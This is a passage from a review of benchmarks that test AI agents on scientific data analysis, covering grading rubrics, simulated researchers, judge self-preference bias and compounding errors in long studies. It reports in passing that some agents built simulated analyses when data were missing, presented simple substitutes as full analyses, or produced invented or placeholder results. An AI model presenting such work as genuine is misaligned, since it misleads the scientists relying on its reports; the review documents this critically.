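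The tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8 are more doubtful. The best model averaged 81.8% on them, and the ten models tested averaged 66.2%, compared with 75.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that Opus 4.8 is better at writing challenging tasks. Ambiguity could partly explain the lower scores, because two model judges rated its tasks as less clearly answerable in all three fields (in computational biology, 3.1 out of 5 against 4.1). Those ratings are weak evidence, though, because the same judges gave only 2.4 to CompBioBench, a set of computational biology tasks written by people, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 98%.

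Some of the tasks also have a single answer because they prescribe the method. One names the software package and version to use for predicting which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system. Another specifies the standard method for calculating the surface area of a porous solid, but the agent must find the part of the data where that method applies.

Each task cost between $22 and $58 with Opus 4.8 and about $110 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is cheap enough that developers could replace the tasks whenever models can solve them. The main drawback of the approach is that it is less realistic. A person or model planted the obstacle and decided what the right response to it was, whereas a scientist with real data can't know whether there is an obstacle at all.

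### A list of decisions that experts accept

*BLADE* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) kept the real data and replaced the single answer with a list of acceptable decisions. It has 12 datasets with research questions, including the one about red cards. Eleven experienced analysts worked on the questions independently and recorded each decision they made. GPT-4 then suggested alternatives, and the analysts judged whether each decision from their colleagues or GPT-4 was justified. Finally, they met to settle the unclear cases, which left 536 accepted decisions, or about 45 per dataset.

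The analysts mostly accepted one another's choices, with 80% agreement on which variables to consider and 75% on how to prepare the data. Their agreement with GPT-4's suggestions was only 13% and 27%, so in 2024 a model couldn't have written the list of acceptable choices alone.

No list of acceptable answers can be complete, but grading each decision separately brings the list much closer than grading whole analyses. The 29 teams in the football study used 21 different combinations of adjustment variables, and 15 of those combinations came from one team each. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations so far that are one of a kind. A thirtieth team would therefore have had about a 52% chance (15/29) of using a new combination. But the teams chose individual variables 81 times in total, and only three of those choices were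 unique to one team, so the chance that the next variable would be new was about 4% (3/81).

An agent tested on BLADE submits a list of the variables that matter and the role of each, a function that prepares the data, and a function that fits a statistical model. The grader matches each of these three parts to the experts' list in a different way.

GPT-4o matches variables whose descriptions mean the same thing, such as "player physicality" and "how physically imposing the player is". The variables must also have the same role in the analysis, so one that an expert adjusted for doesn't match one that the agent treats as the outcome.

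GPT-4o breaks the agent's data preparation code into single steps, and the grader arranges them in a graph that shows which columns each step uses and changes. Two programs match if they produce the same values in a column, even if they do unrelated steps in a different order. The grader can also match programs that take roughly the same steps. An agent that makes a mistake late in the preparation still gets credit for the columns it got right earlier.

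To evaluate the statistical model, GPT-4o describes the agent's code in words and compares the description with the experts' models. Two of the paper's authors checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found 92% to 97% of them correct, depending on the step.

The score combines precision, which measures how much of the agent's work matches the experts' list, with coverage, the share of that list that ten separate runs reach together. The best system in 2024, an agent using GPT-4o, scored 44.8 out of 100. AI models tended to repeat the same basic analysis. Ten runs typically covered less than 13% of the experts' statistical models and less than 27% of their ways of preparing the data. Agents that could explore the data did better than models that wrote the analysis in one go.

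Coverage may deserve less weight. Suppose an agent always made the same fully justified choices, and these made up 15% of the list. Its precision would be 100% and its coverage 15%, giving a harmonic mean of 26%. Yet a scientist who wants one good analysis would be happy with this agent. Coverage is more relevant to a multiverse analysis, where the agent has to think of the alternatives.

BLADE also doesn't measure whether the agent's conclusion is right, because Gu and colleagues left interpretation out. And decisions that are acceptable separately may not work together. In the hospital example, one analyst might study recovery by day 30 and another the time until discharge. Both are reasonable, but an agent that prepared the data for one and chose a model for the other could get a lot of credit for an analysis that makes no sense.

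### Letting the agent ask

A human analyst who received the doctor's vague request would ask what "recover" meant. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts 200 tasks, 40 from each of five benchmarks including DiscoveryBench, so that an agent can also ask for clarification. A second copy of the agent's model plays the researcher who wants the analysis.

SciConvBench's tasks test clarification most directly. The agent receives a request with missing or contradictory details, and a simulated researcher has the full version. The agent can ask the researcher up to ten questions before writing a final specification, which the grader compares with the full version. The agent doesn't carry out the calculation. In one case, it was asked to find how far a vertical bar stretches under its own weight. It asked whether the bar was uniform, fixed at the top and free of any other load.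 The researcher confirmed this, and the agent wrote down the assumptions and the formula that follows from them.

In the other tasks, the agent inspects the material and proposes an approach, which the researcher must approve before the work goes ahead. The researcher then reviews the result and either asks for a specific revision or ends the conversation. In the tasks from ASI-Bench, the agent sees only the objective, while the researcher has advice on the method. The agent can therefore learn through conversation what a more detailed instruction would have told it.

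The simulated researcher doesn't know the reference answer, so the agent can't always resolve an ambiguity by asking. In one task, the agent had to compare the number of genes with altered activity in three tissues, but the instructions didn't specify how strong the statistical evidence for each gene had to be. The agent proposed a common cutoff, and the researcher agreed to it unless the data file specified another. Making the choice explicit was good practice, but neither knew which cutoff the reference analysis had used. The choice probably made no difference here, since the agent counted 194 genes in one tissue and 88 and 14 in the others. If the counts had been closer, the agent could have failed even though the researcher had approved its cutoff.

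Wu and colleagues ran each task with a plain researcher and with four personas that differ in background, language and manner. The table shows some of the 23 systems they tested. "Facts recovered" is the share of missing details that the agent obtained. It applies only to the incomplete requests from SciConvBench.

| Model | Score, plain researcher | Score, average of four personas | Facts recovered |
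|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.0 | 47.1 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.5 | 50.6 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 48.2 | 48.2 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.9 | 46.2 | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5 | 37.6 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.1 | 32.0 | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 26.4 | 31.6 | 68% |

The best models are evidently good at getting missing details from a cooperative researcher, but the highest scores are only about 50 out of 100, so they are not as good at the rest of the work. Gemini 3.7 Flash recovered fewer facts than the older Gemini 3 Flash but scored 16 points higher overall, which suggests that asking and analysing are separate abilities. This comparison is loose because the scores cover all five benchmarks. Each score also depends on both the model and the researcher, because a weaker model has to work with a weaker researcher.

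The personas made little difference to the scores. For 20 of the 23 systems, the average with personas was within three points of the score with the plain researcher, and the uncertainty in a typical score is larger than that. The personas had more effect on how the agents behaved. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote more for the two personas who liked detail. The personas probably don't resemble real scientists. One is a woman over 85 from Eastern Europe with no formal education, who speaks only Mandarin and whose formative decade was the 1920s.

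Conversation can also keep an agent from submitting an analysis. If the researcher never approves its approach, the agent may run out of turns and score zero. Qwen3.8-Flash failed to submit in 180 of its 878 scored attempts, though other causes, such as limits on the length of its output, may have contributed.

The experiment can't show how much asking helps because every setting included a researcher. To measure that, Wu and colleagues would need to give the same agents the same vague instructions with no researcher to ask. The SciConvBench tasks come closest to a useful test because they record which missing facts the agent obtained. A grader could do the same on the hospital task by checking whether the agent asked at what point the nurse recorded severity.

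## How do tasks and results differ between disciplines?

The hospital's analyst works with one small table and ordinary statistics software. A geneticist may have a table with a row for each of 200,000 cells, and a geographer may have satellite images instead of a table. The field determines which programs an agent has to use, which of its mistakes will produce no error message, and how much of its work a script can check.

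| Field | Typical data | Specialist software | Usual output | What a grader can check | A typical silent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics | Gene activity in each cell, DNA variants | scDRS, which links cells to diseases | A label or score for each cell | Agreement with experts' labels or scores | Leaving noisy genes in the data |
| Chemistry and materials | Spectra, X-ray patterns, voltage curves, microscope images | Programs that fit peaks or solve crystal structures | A structure, a particle size or an explanation | Recalculated values, within a tolerance | Mixing units |
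| Geography | Map layers and grids of pixels | QGIS | A new map layer, or a figure for each area | Shapes and values in the output file | Combining layers that use different coordinates |
| Astronomy and physics | Lists of photons, instrument records | Gammapy, for gamma rays | A physical quantity, such as brightness | The number, within a tolerance | Ignoring the order of the measurements |
| Psychology and social science | Surveys and public records | R and Stata | An effect and a verdict on a claim | Agreement with a human team's verdict | Translating code in a way that changes the estimate |

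### Genomics: naming cells

In *SKILLFOUNDRY*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex data on 228,635 cells from developing human hearts. The data included the activity of 238 genes in each cell and the cell's position in the tissue. Codex had to identify each cell's type, such as smooth muscle. It grouped similar cells, looked for genes typical of each type and left ambiguous cells unlabelled.

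Codex assigned 81.1% of the cells to one of eight main types and matched the reference label for 68.5%. Shen and colleagues then gave it a "skill", a package of instructions and code their system had prepared for this task. With the skill, Codex assigned 99.2% of the cells to a main type and matched the reference label for 82.9%.

If both match rates are shares of all the cells, as the paper's definition suggests, the skill raised the match rate mostly by making Codex leave fewer cells blank. In that case, Codex's labels matched the reference labels for about 84% of the cells it labelled, both without the skill (68.5/81.1) and with it (82.9/99.2). Some biologists would prefer the blanks, and a grader that reports only the match rate can't take that into account. The reference labels also come from an earlier analysis, a problem that GeneBench avoids by simulating its data.

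A second task used scDRS, a program that combines gene activity with genetic studies of a trait to find the cells involved in it. Biomni, a general biomedical agent, often omitted the setting that filters out noisy genes, but scDRS still scored every cell. When given a skill for this task, Biomni matched the experts' scores exactly in two of three runs.

### Chemistry and materials: explaining why a catalyst fails

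Chemists often have to combine many kinds of measurement to explain one observation. In one SciWorkBench task, the agent has to explain why some forms of ruthenium oxide last much longer than others as catalysts for releasing oxygen from water in acid. The agent receives a published article's data, including 26 worksheets, 72 curves and two atomic structures.

The AI must choose one of five explanations: ruthenium dissolves, its oxidation state changes, water-related changes occur inside the catalyst, the surface where the reaction happens is unstable, or processes inside the catalyst and at its surface act together. The reference answer is the last one.

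Mismatched units are an obvious source of error here. One catalyst lasted 64.1 seconds and another lasted 549 hours, so the second lasted about 30,800 times as long (549 × 3,600 / 64.1). An agent that didn't convert the hours to seconds would get 8.6, which also looks believable.

The task's 100-point rubric gives 20 points for accounting for the data, 30 for recalculated numbers, 25 for comparing the explanations, 20 for the report and its reasoning, and 5 for the file list and a figure. Choosing the right explanation is worth only 5 of the 25 comparison points, so an agent could choose the wrong one and still score above 90. The low value makes some sense because a guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, but it means a high score doesn't show that the agent chose the right explanation.

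The agent is instructed to choose its own analyses, but the rubric also gives marks for particular calculations, such as the ratio (64.4) between the amounts of water two samples release when heated. A sound analysis based on other evidence would lose marks unless the list of required output fields names these quantities.

### Geography: measuring the right distance

Every map file uses a coordinate system to record places as numbers, and files that use different systems give the same street different numbers. *GISAgentBench* (Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the agent extends each census tract in New York by 400 metres and calculates what percentage of the enlarged area is parkland. The agent has to convert the tracts and parks to one coordinate system, draw the enlarged areas, find where they overlap with parks and divide each overlap by the enlarged area. If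 the coordinates are in feet, as in a common system for New York, an agent that enters 400 extends each tract by only 122 metres, but the program still produces a believable percentage for every tract.

The benchmark has 349 tasks based on questions from GIS Stack Exchange, a forum for people who work with maps. Pothuri and colleagues started with about 110,000 discussions, used automatic filters and GPT-5-mini to reduce them to roughly 2,000, and then removed tasks that were too short, too similar or impossible to reproduce. They adapted each question to new data from one of six areas, so the answer on the forum no longer applies. Claude Fable 5 wrote the reference solutions, and three experts from the team checked them step by step.

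The experts also marked each task's likely pitfalls in advance, and many tasks have more than one. Mismatched coordinates are a risk in 244 tasks. Pixels with no measurement are a risk in 90, because a program may average them as if they were real values. The boundary is ambiguous in 180 tasks. For example, a request for buildings inside a district doesn't specify whether to include those that touch its edge. Some failures could therefore come from a different but reasonable reading of the request.

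The best of six models solved 32.7% of the tasks, although most models' outputs were close to the reference. As in GeneBench, small error rates compound over many steps. The reference solutions average 11.7 operations, so if every operation had the same independent chance of success, that chance would have to be about 91% for an agent to solve 32.7% of the tasks (0.91^11.7 ≈ 0.33).

Pothuri and colleagues note that, among older geography benchmarks, GeoAnalystBench compares the agent's code with the reference code, while GeoBenchX has a model compare the steps. Scores from these benchmarks measure something different from a check of the finished map, even when the tasks are similar.

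### Astronomy and physics: recovering a known quantity

Gamma-ray telescopes produce lists of particle events, each with a direction, time and energy. Astronomers use the Python package Gammapy to turn these lists into measurements of a source. In *Agent-based code generation for the Gammapy framework*, Kostunin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2025) built an agent and a test suite for Gammapy.

One test asks how many observations of a source the archive contains, and the answer must match exactly. Another asks for the source's total energy flux and its spectral index, Γ, each within a tolerance. The index describes how quickly the number of photons falls as their energy, E, rises:

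number of photons at energy E ∝ E^(−Γ)

If Γ is 2, photons with ten times the energy are a hundred times rarer. To measure Γ, the agent has to subtract the background, which it estimates from patches of sky as far from the centre of the telescope's view as the source is. Patches at other distances can have a different background, so using them could change the measured Γ without stopping the program. The numerical check would catch the mistake if the change exceeded the tolerance.

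The most complicated task is to fit a model of the source's shape and spectrum together. It has the weakest test, because the script passes if it finishes within the time limit.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 passed all the smaller tasks, but the harness checks each attempt and sends failures back to the model until it passes or runs out of attempts. An astronomer studying a new source could not give the model this feedback, because there is no known flux to check against. The evidence is also weak, because the paper gives the results in only a few sentences and a language model wrote the paper's text from the agent's source code.

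In laboratory physics, the order of the measurements can matter as much as their values. A magnet's response to a given field depends on whether the field has been rising or falling. Suppose a magnet reads +5 at zero field when the field is falling and −5 when it is rising. An agent that sorts the readings by field and fits one curve would get 0 at zero field and report that the magnet keeps no magnetisation. In a SciWorkBench task of this kind, some agents failed to use the measurement order to separate the rising-field readings from the falling-field ones.

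### Psychology and social science: testing a claim on new data

Social scientists distinguish between reproducing a result (getting it again from the same data) and replicating it (testing it on new data). *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests replication, using 39 published claims from fields such as economics, psychology and political science that human teams had already tested on new data. Of these, 20 met the teams' criteria, generally a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 19 didn't. An agent that always answered that the claim replicated would therefore be right only 51% of the time.

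The agent first extracts the details of the claim and searches the web for suitable new data. The benchmark supplies the right data after the search, so a failed search doesn't ruin the later stages. The agent then registers a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the claim meets the criteria. GPT-4o compares most of the work with the human teams' documents, for a total of 3,128 graded items.

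Registering a plan prevents an analyst from trying many methods and reporting only the one that worked. If there is no real effect, each test has a 5% chance of a significant result, and 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). In *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, the Center for Open Science (2026), which leads the project, compares this step to the standards of rigorous human research. But the agents already have the new data when they write their plans, and they often explore the data first. An agent could try out an analysis before registering it, so the plan offers less protection than one written before anybody has seen the data.

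| Model | Plan (out of 100) | Execution (out of 100) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.4 | 95.1 | 30 of 39 |
| o3 | 83.8 | 95.2 | 26 of 39 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 80.5 | 24 of 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.2 | 69.1 | 19 of 39 |

GPT-5 and o3 ran the analyses almost equally well, but both got many verdicts wrong. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse than an agent that always said "yes". GPT-5 led o3 by only four studies. All four models tested are now old.

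In these runs, the agents translated code from languages such as R into Python. This reduced crashes, but mistakes in translation sometimes changed the estimates and led to the wrong verdict. The agents were weakest at searching for data. GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 of the 19 studies with data on the web, but found every required source for only three.

AI systems did much better in other social science tests. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild the analyses of 48 papers that people had already reproduced, and called them "quite successful". Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) report that their language-model system reached the original study's conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for human analysts.

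The 96% measures agreement with the original study, so a system that endorsed every published claim would score 100%. The figure therefore doesn't show that the system is a better analyst than the humans, who may have disagreed for good reasons, as the 29 teams in the football study sometimes did. *ReplicatorBench* is harder to pass by agreeing with every claim because nearly half of its claims failed to replicate.

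### Combining several kinds of data

Many research questions need more than one kind of data. *Towards Multimodal Data-Driven Scientific Discovery Powered by LLM Agents* (Liu, Zeng and Liu, 2026) introduced MoSciBench to test AI on such questions. Its 88 tasks come from published studies in six fields and use seven types of data.

According to a machine-written summary on the website Papernotes, one task is to test whether rainfall varies more where the land is rugged. The agent has to match an image of each map square with its rainfall record, using a label such as 31S_53W. It then turns the image into a measure of ruggedness, calculates how much the rainfall varies and correlates the two. It still gets a correlation if it pairs the images with the wrong records.

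The best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, answered 48.94% of the questions correctly. Of its failures, 28 (more than 60%) came from combining the data incorrectly, 12 from modelling and 5 from reasoning.

Dividing the work into explicit steps with checks raised average accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Adding knowledge about the field instead lowered it by 3.5 points, according to Papernotes. These differences amount to only about five and three tasks, but they make sense if the agent's main difficulty is keeping track of which records belong together.

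### SciWorkBench: one benchmark for four sciences

Zhang and colleagues designed SciWorkBench to cover biology, chemistry, materials science and physics in a common format. Domain experts proposed tasks from publications or their own research. Automatic checks screened for missing information and contradictions between the instruction and the rubric, and independent experts then reviewed each task's realism and scientific validity. After trial runs with agents, 98 of the 647 candidate tasks (15%) remained.

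The team tested 13 model-harness pairs, all without internet access. Mean scores ranged from 22.12 to 57.38. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex ranked first overall but led only in biology, where it scored 54.46. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code led in chemistry and materials with 67.59, and Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code led in physics with 57.23.

Qwen3.8-Max's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in physics is fragile because a single task could account for all of it. The published averages fit best if about 45 tasks are in biology, 37 in chemistry and materials, and 16 in physics. The lead averages about one point per task, or 17 points in total across 16 physics tasks, each scored out of 100. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they repeated runs very little.

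Four models ran under both harnesses. The table gives the score under Claude Code minus the score under Codex.

| Model | All tasks | Biology | Chemistry and materials | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +14.1 | +9.2 | +19.8 | +14.9 |
| Kimi K3 | +6.6 | +4.6 | +9.5 | +5.4 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | −5.6 | −5.1 | −10.6 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −15.5 | −15.3 | −15.0 | −18.1 |

For three models, the difference between harnesses goes in the same direction in every field, so chance probably doesn't explain the largest differences. Seed2.1 Pro's reversal in physics could easily be noise. These results suggest that neither harness is better for science in general.

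#### Did the judge favour its own work?

GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex graded all the outputs, including its own, and finished 0.07 points ahead of Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues removed information that identified the models and gave the judge no access to the environments where the agents had worked. This prevents bias based on a model's name, but a judge may still give higher scores to outputs in its own style.

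In the medical study *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced the effect.

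Detailed rubrics don't stop judges from favoring their own output either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program could verify and found that judges could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed item when the output was their own. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no such preference in blind tests when models judged selections from a shared list, which carry no writing style. Wording and style therefore probably cause much of the bias, and SciWorkBench's reports and code contain plenty of both.

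GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 should count as tied. GPT-5.6 Sol's average lead of 0.07 points over 98 tasks is about seven points in total, less than a single eight-point item in the catalyst rubric, and a bias much smaller than the one in the medical study could produce it. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its maximum reasoning setting, while Opus 5 ran at "high". If the estimated task counts are right, the published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the field averages would put Opus 5 ahead by 57.6 to 57.3. Opus 5's lead of nearly eight points over third-placed Qwen3.8-Max is more trustworthy, because a judge's preference for its own work can't explain it.

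#### How the agents failed

Zhang and colleagues identify three patterns in the failures. In the first, the agent has the relevant scientific knowledge but follows the wrong procedure. In a task on proteins from a mixture of human cells and microbes, the agent found that the raw measurements were missing and built a simulated analysis from reference lists instead.

Agents also combined different kinds of evidence badly. To measure particles in a microscope image, an agent has to recognise the particles by eye, trace their outlines and convert pixels to real distances. Some agents estimated the sizes by eye, while others relied only on brightness and counted parts of the background as particles.

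The third pattern is failing to reconsider an early decision. When solving a crystal structure from X-ray data, agents kept refining models that were chemically implausible or fitted the data badly, when they should have returned to their initial choice of the crystal's symmetry. They treated a program running to completion as evidence of progress. *DISCERN* (2026) found a related weakness. In 126 of 425 evaluations where an agent fully recognised a problem with an analysis, it got only half marks for adjusting its conclusion.

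These examples don't show how common each pattern is, and some of the failures may not be entirely the agents' fault. The paper describes the computing environment as having all the necessary software, yet in a task on electron microscope images the agent lacked specialist tools and couldn't install them. The agent was still wrong to present a simple substitute as the full analysis, but nobody could have completed the requested analysis with the tools available.

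### Do gaps between fields reflect ability?

Chemistry results vary between benchmarks. In SciWorkBench, chemistry and materials science are the easiest, with an average of 45.5 across the 13 pairs, compared with 41.0 in biology and 38.9 in physics. In *NatureBench*, agents matched the published result on 18.2% of molecular design tasks, compared with 37.5% in protein biology. In *OSWorld-Science* (2026), which tests the use of scientific software through its graphical interface, OpenAI's Astra scored about 6% in chemistry.

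An agent could be good at interpreting a catalyst's data and bad at designing molecules or operating chemistry software. All three are chemistry, so knowing a task's field is little help in predicting how well an agent will do. *DISCERN* likewise found large differences between types of analysis within a single field.

The grading rule can also change how the fields rank. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent on MoSciBench and graded its answers by both the rule in the benchmark's code and the rule in its paper. The agent's programs ran successfully on every task.

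| Field | Accuracy, rule in the code | Accuracy, rule in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical engineering | 80% | 67% |
| Health psychology | 65% | 47% |
| Climate science | 64% | 43% |
| Earth science | 64% | 36% |
| Population genomics | 54% | 31% |
| Chemistry | 40% | 40% |

Chemistry ranks last under the first rule but ahead of earth science and population genomics under the second. Each field has only 13 to 17 tasks, so a single answer changes a field's score by about seven points, and several of these gaps could be due to chance. *OSWorld-Science* has an even smaller sample in linguistics, where Astra's score of 100% is based on two tasks.

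Success in *NatureBench* ranges from 60.0% in relational reasoning to 17.9% in biomedical modelling. All ten agents had trouble with broadly the same fields, which is too consistent to be luck and suggests that the gaps don't come from one company's training choices. The agents might instead share a weakness, or the published results in some fields might be harder to match.

Testing human experts on the same tasks would help separate these explanations. If agents scored 45 in both chemistry and geography, while chemists scored 90 on the chemistry tasks and geographers scored 50 on theirs, the agents would be close to expert level in geography but far from it in chemistry.

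## What changes when the task is a whole study?

Most of the tasks described so far require one result. A published study has many, and the later ones are calculated from the earlier ones. In the hospital, the analyst might clean the records, estimate the drug's effect, find out which patients benefit most, and work out how many beds the drug would free. If the duplicate rows stay in the table, every later figure is slightly wrong and no error message appears.

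### Why small error rates add up

The chances of success at independent steps multiply, as in the GeneBench example. If each of a study's n steps succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the study, the whole study succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Longest study with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
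| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the encouraging side of this formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible study ten times longer.

The steps of a real study aren't independent, which can raise or lower the completion rate. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps completes 35% of ten-step studies if its failures are scattered at random, but 90% if they all fall in the same tenth of the studies. An agent can also notice and repair an early mistake, which the formula doesn't allow for.

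Steps can get harder as the work goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best one tested this way, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

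To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models that reason before answering didn't become less accurate after seeing their own mistakes. Current agents mostly use such models, so earlier mistakes may reduce their accuracy less.

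Researchers have also tried to estimate how the risk of failure changes during a task by comparing success rates on tasks of different lengths. Ord used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance on a two-hour task. Ord withdrew this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task.

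Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that completion rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds at 99% of the steps in easy tasks and 80% in hard ones, and half the tasks at each length are easy. It completes 64% of five-step tasks and 51% of ten-step tasks. If the risk per step were constant and the same in every task, it would complete only 41% of ten-step tasks (0.64²). The risk therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task.

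Zhao also gave two open reasoning models a short and a long version of the same task. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on the steps that both versions shared when the task was longer. The longer lists in the prompt explained a large part of the difference. So p can depend on n. The formula is still a fair first guess, since *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that geometric decay fitted better than two alternatives for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until some critical length and then dropped.

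### Rebuilding 20 published studies

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of study-length work in biology. The whole team worked at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for research. The team's earlier benchmark, BixBench, tested much shorter analyses.

Each of BixBench3's 20 tasks comes from a published paper. The agent receives the research objective, the raw data, a list of files to produce and guidance on method. The guidance names the tools, settings, comparisons and filters, so the benchmark tests only whether an agent can carry out a given plan.

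In one task, the agent must process two kinds of sequencing data from normal worms and worms that lack a gene called TCER-1. One kind measures messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making proteins, and the other measures small RNAs that regulate it. The agent then combines the results to find genes whose regulation and activity change together. Koch and colleagues represent each study as a dependency graph, in which arrows lead from the raw data to the files calculated from them, and from those files to later ones. The 20 graphs contain 138 artifacts, between 4 and 14 per study. The raw data average 67 GB per task and range from 7 to 241 GB.

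A script compares each artifact with the published version and multiplies together up to four measures of agreement. For a table of gene activity, it might multiply the F1 score for the genes, the F1 score for the samples and the concordance of the values. Concordance is like correlation, but it also penalises differences in scale, so values that are all double the published ones would lower the score. Multiplying makes the grading strict, because an artifact needs 0.80 to pass and a table with 0.92 on all three measures would score only 0.78.

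The pass mark is based on expert ratings of 25 artifacts, all produced by the model GLM 5.2, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or 5 meant that any differences from the published version left its main interpretation intact. Artifacts with these ratings scored 0.80 on average, and Koch and colleagues made that the pass mark. Using an average as a minimum probably makes the benchmark reject some work that its own experts would accept. If the acceptable artifacts were spread evenly around 0.80, half of them would fail.

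A model's score is the share of artifacts that pass in each task, averaged across tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 13 models in the paper, at 0.48. Edison Scientific's leaderboard, *BixBench3* (2026), has since added newer models.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59 | October |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.515 | $65 | September |
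| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42 | September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44 | September |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $34 | August |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | $15 | August |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.406 | $41 | August |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | $129 | August |

The gain since August is 0.043, which is less than one complete study out of 20. With so few tasks, the order of the top models could easily be due to chance. The most expensive model was one of the weaker ones. Across the original 13 models, an attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average, and the longest attempts ran to the 24-hour limit.

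Claude Opus 5 ranked seventh in August, largely because of formatting errors. On one task, the instructions specified column names such as "col0_tpm", but the model used the names of the plant varieties, so the grader treated the columns as missing. It made this kind of error on three tasks. Without those tasks, it scored 0.455 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.458. The implied average on the three tasks was about 0.13 for Opus 5 and about 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

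The score treats an error like a misnamed column the same as a silent error in the table, as a failed artifact, even though a scientist could rename the column in a minute and might need days to find the silent error. It is still fair to count the misnamed column as an error, since the instructions were clear and another program reading the files would fail too.

A score near 0.5 also doesn't show how many studies an agent can complete. Every artifact might pass in half the studies, or half the artifacts might pass in every study. A biologist would much prefer the first, because some studies would be finished.

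### Do long chains and large files cause the failures?

Koch and colleagues sorted the artifacts by depth, the number of analysis stages between them and the raw data. Averaged over the 13 models, 30% passed at the first stage, 44% at the second and 24% at the third or later. The abstract combines the first two groups, giving 36% for one or two stages and 24% for three or more. In a shorter account also called *BixBench3*, Koch (2026) cites only the 30% and the 24% as evidence that performance generally declines, leaving out the 44%, which doesn't fit that description.

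These rates fit the simple formula poorly. If each stage passed independently 30% of the time, an artifact at the third stage would pass 2.7% of the time (0.3³), about a ninth of the actual rate. One likely reason is that an artifact can fail its own test and still be good enough for the next step. For example, if every value in a table of gene activity is 50% too high, the table loses marks for concordance, but the genes that differ between normal and altered worms may be the same. The kinds of file also change later in the chain. Many early artifacts are huge tables of counts, and some later ones are lists of genes or biological pathways, which may be easier or harder to match regardless of the chain's length.

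The effect of data size looks clearer. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data, 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, and only 0.10 above 100 GB. But judging from the published averages, only about three of the 20 tasks are in the largest group, so one unusual study could change the result a lot.

The effect of data size is also hard to separate from the effect of the time limit. Every agent had 24 hours, 32 processors, 128 GB of memory and a 500 GB disk, so an agent with 200 GB of data had much less room to start over after a mistake. Koch and colleagues chose papers they judged feasible within these limits, but an analysis that fits into 24 hours may not fit if the agent has to repeat it. The scientific field could matter too. Models did worst in neuroscience and cell biology, but 20 tasks across nine fields are too few to separate a field's difficulty from the size of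 its files. A better test would use one large study in three versions: a tenth of the data, all of it, and all of it with a longer time limit.

Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read a condensed record of each run and tag the failures. In the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, agents stopped too early about twice as often as in all runs and got stuck repeating a failing command 2.2 times as often. Missing data and invented or placeholder results were also more common. These failures look more like trouble managing a long job than a series of small statistical mistakes. Models with more tags had much lower scores (a correlation of −0.92), but GPT-5.5 could see the grades when it assigned the tags, so some of that correlation comes from the tagging method.

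### Understanding a paper and missing its numbers

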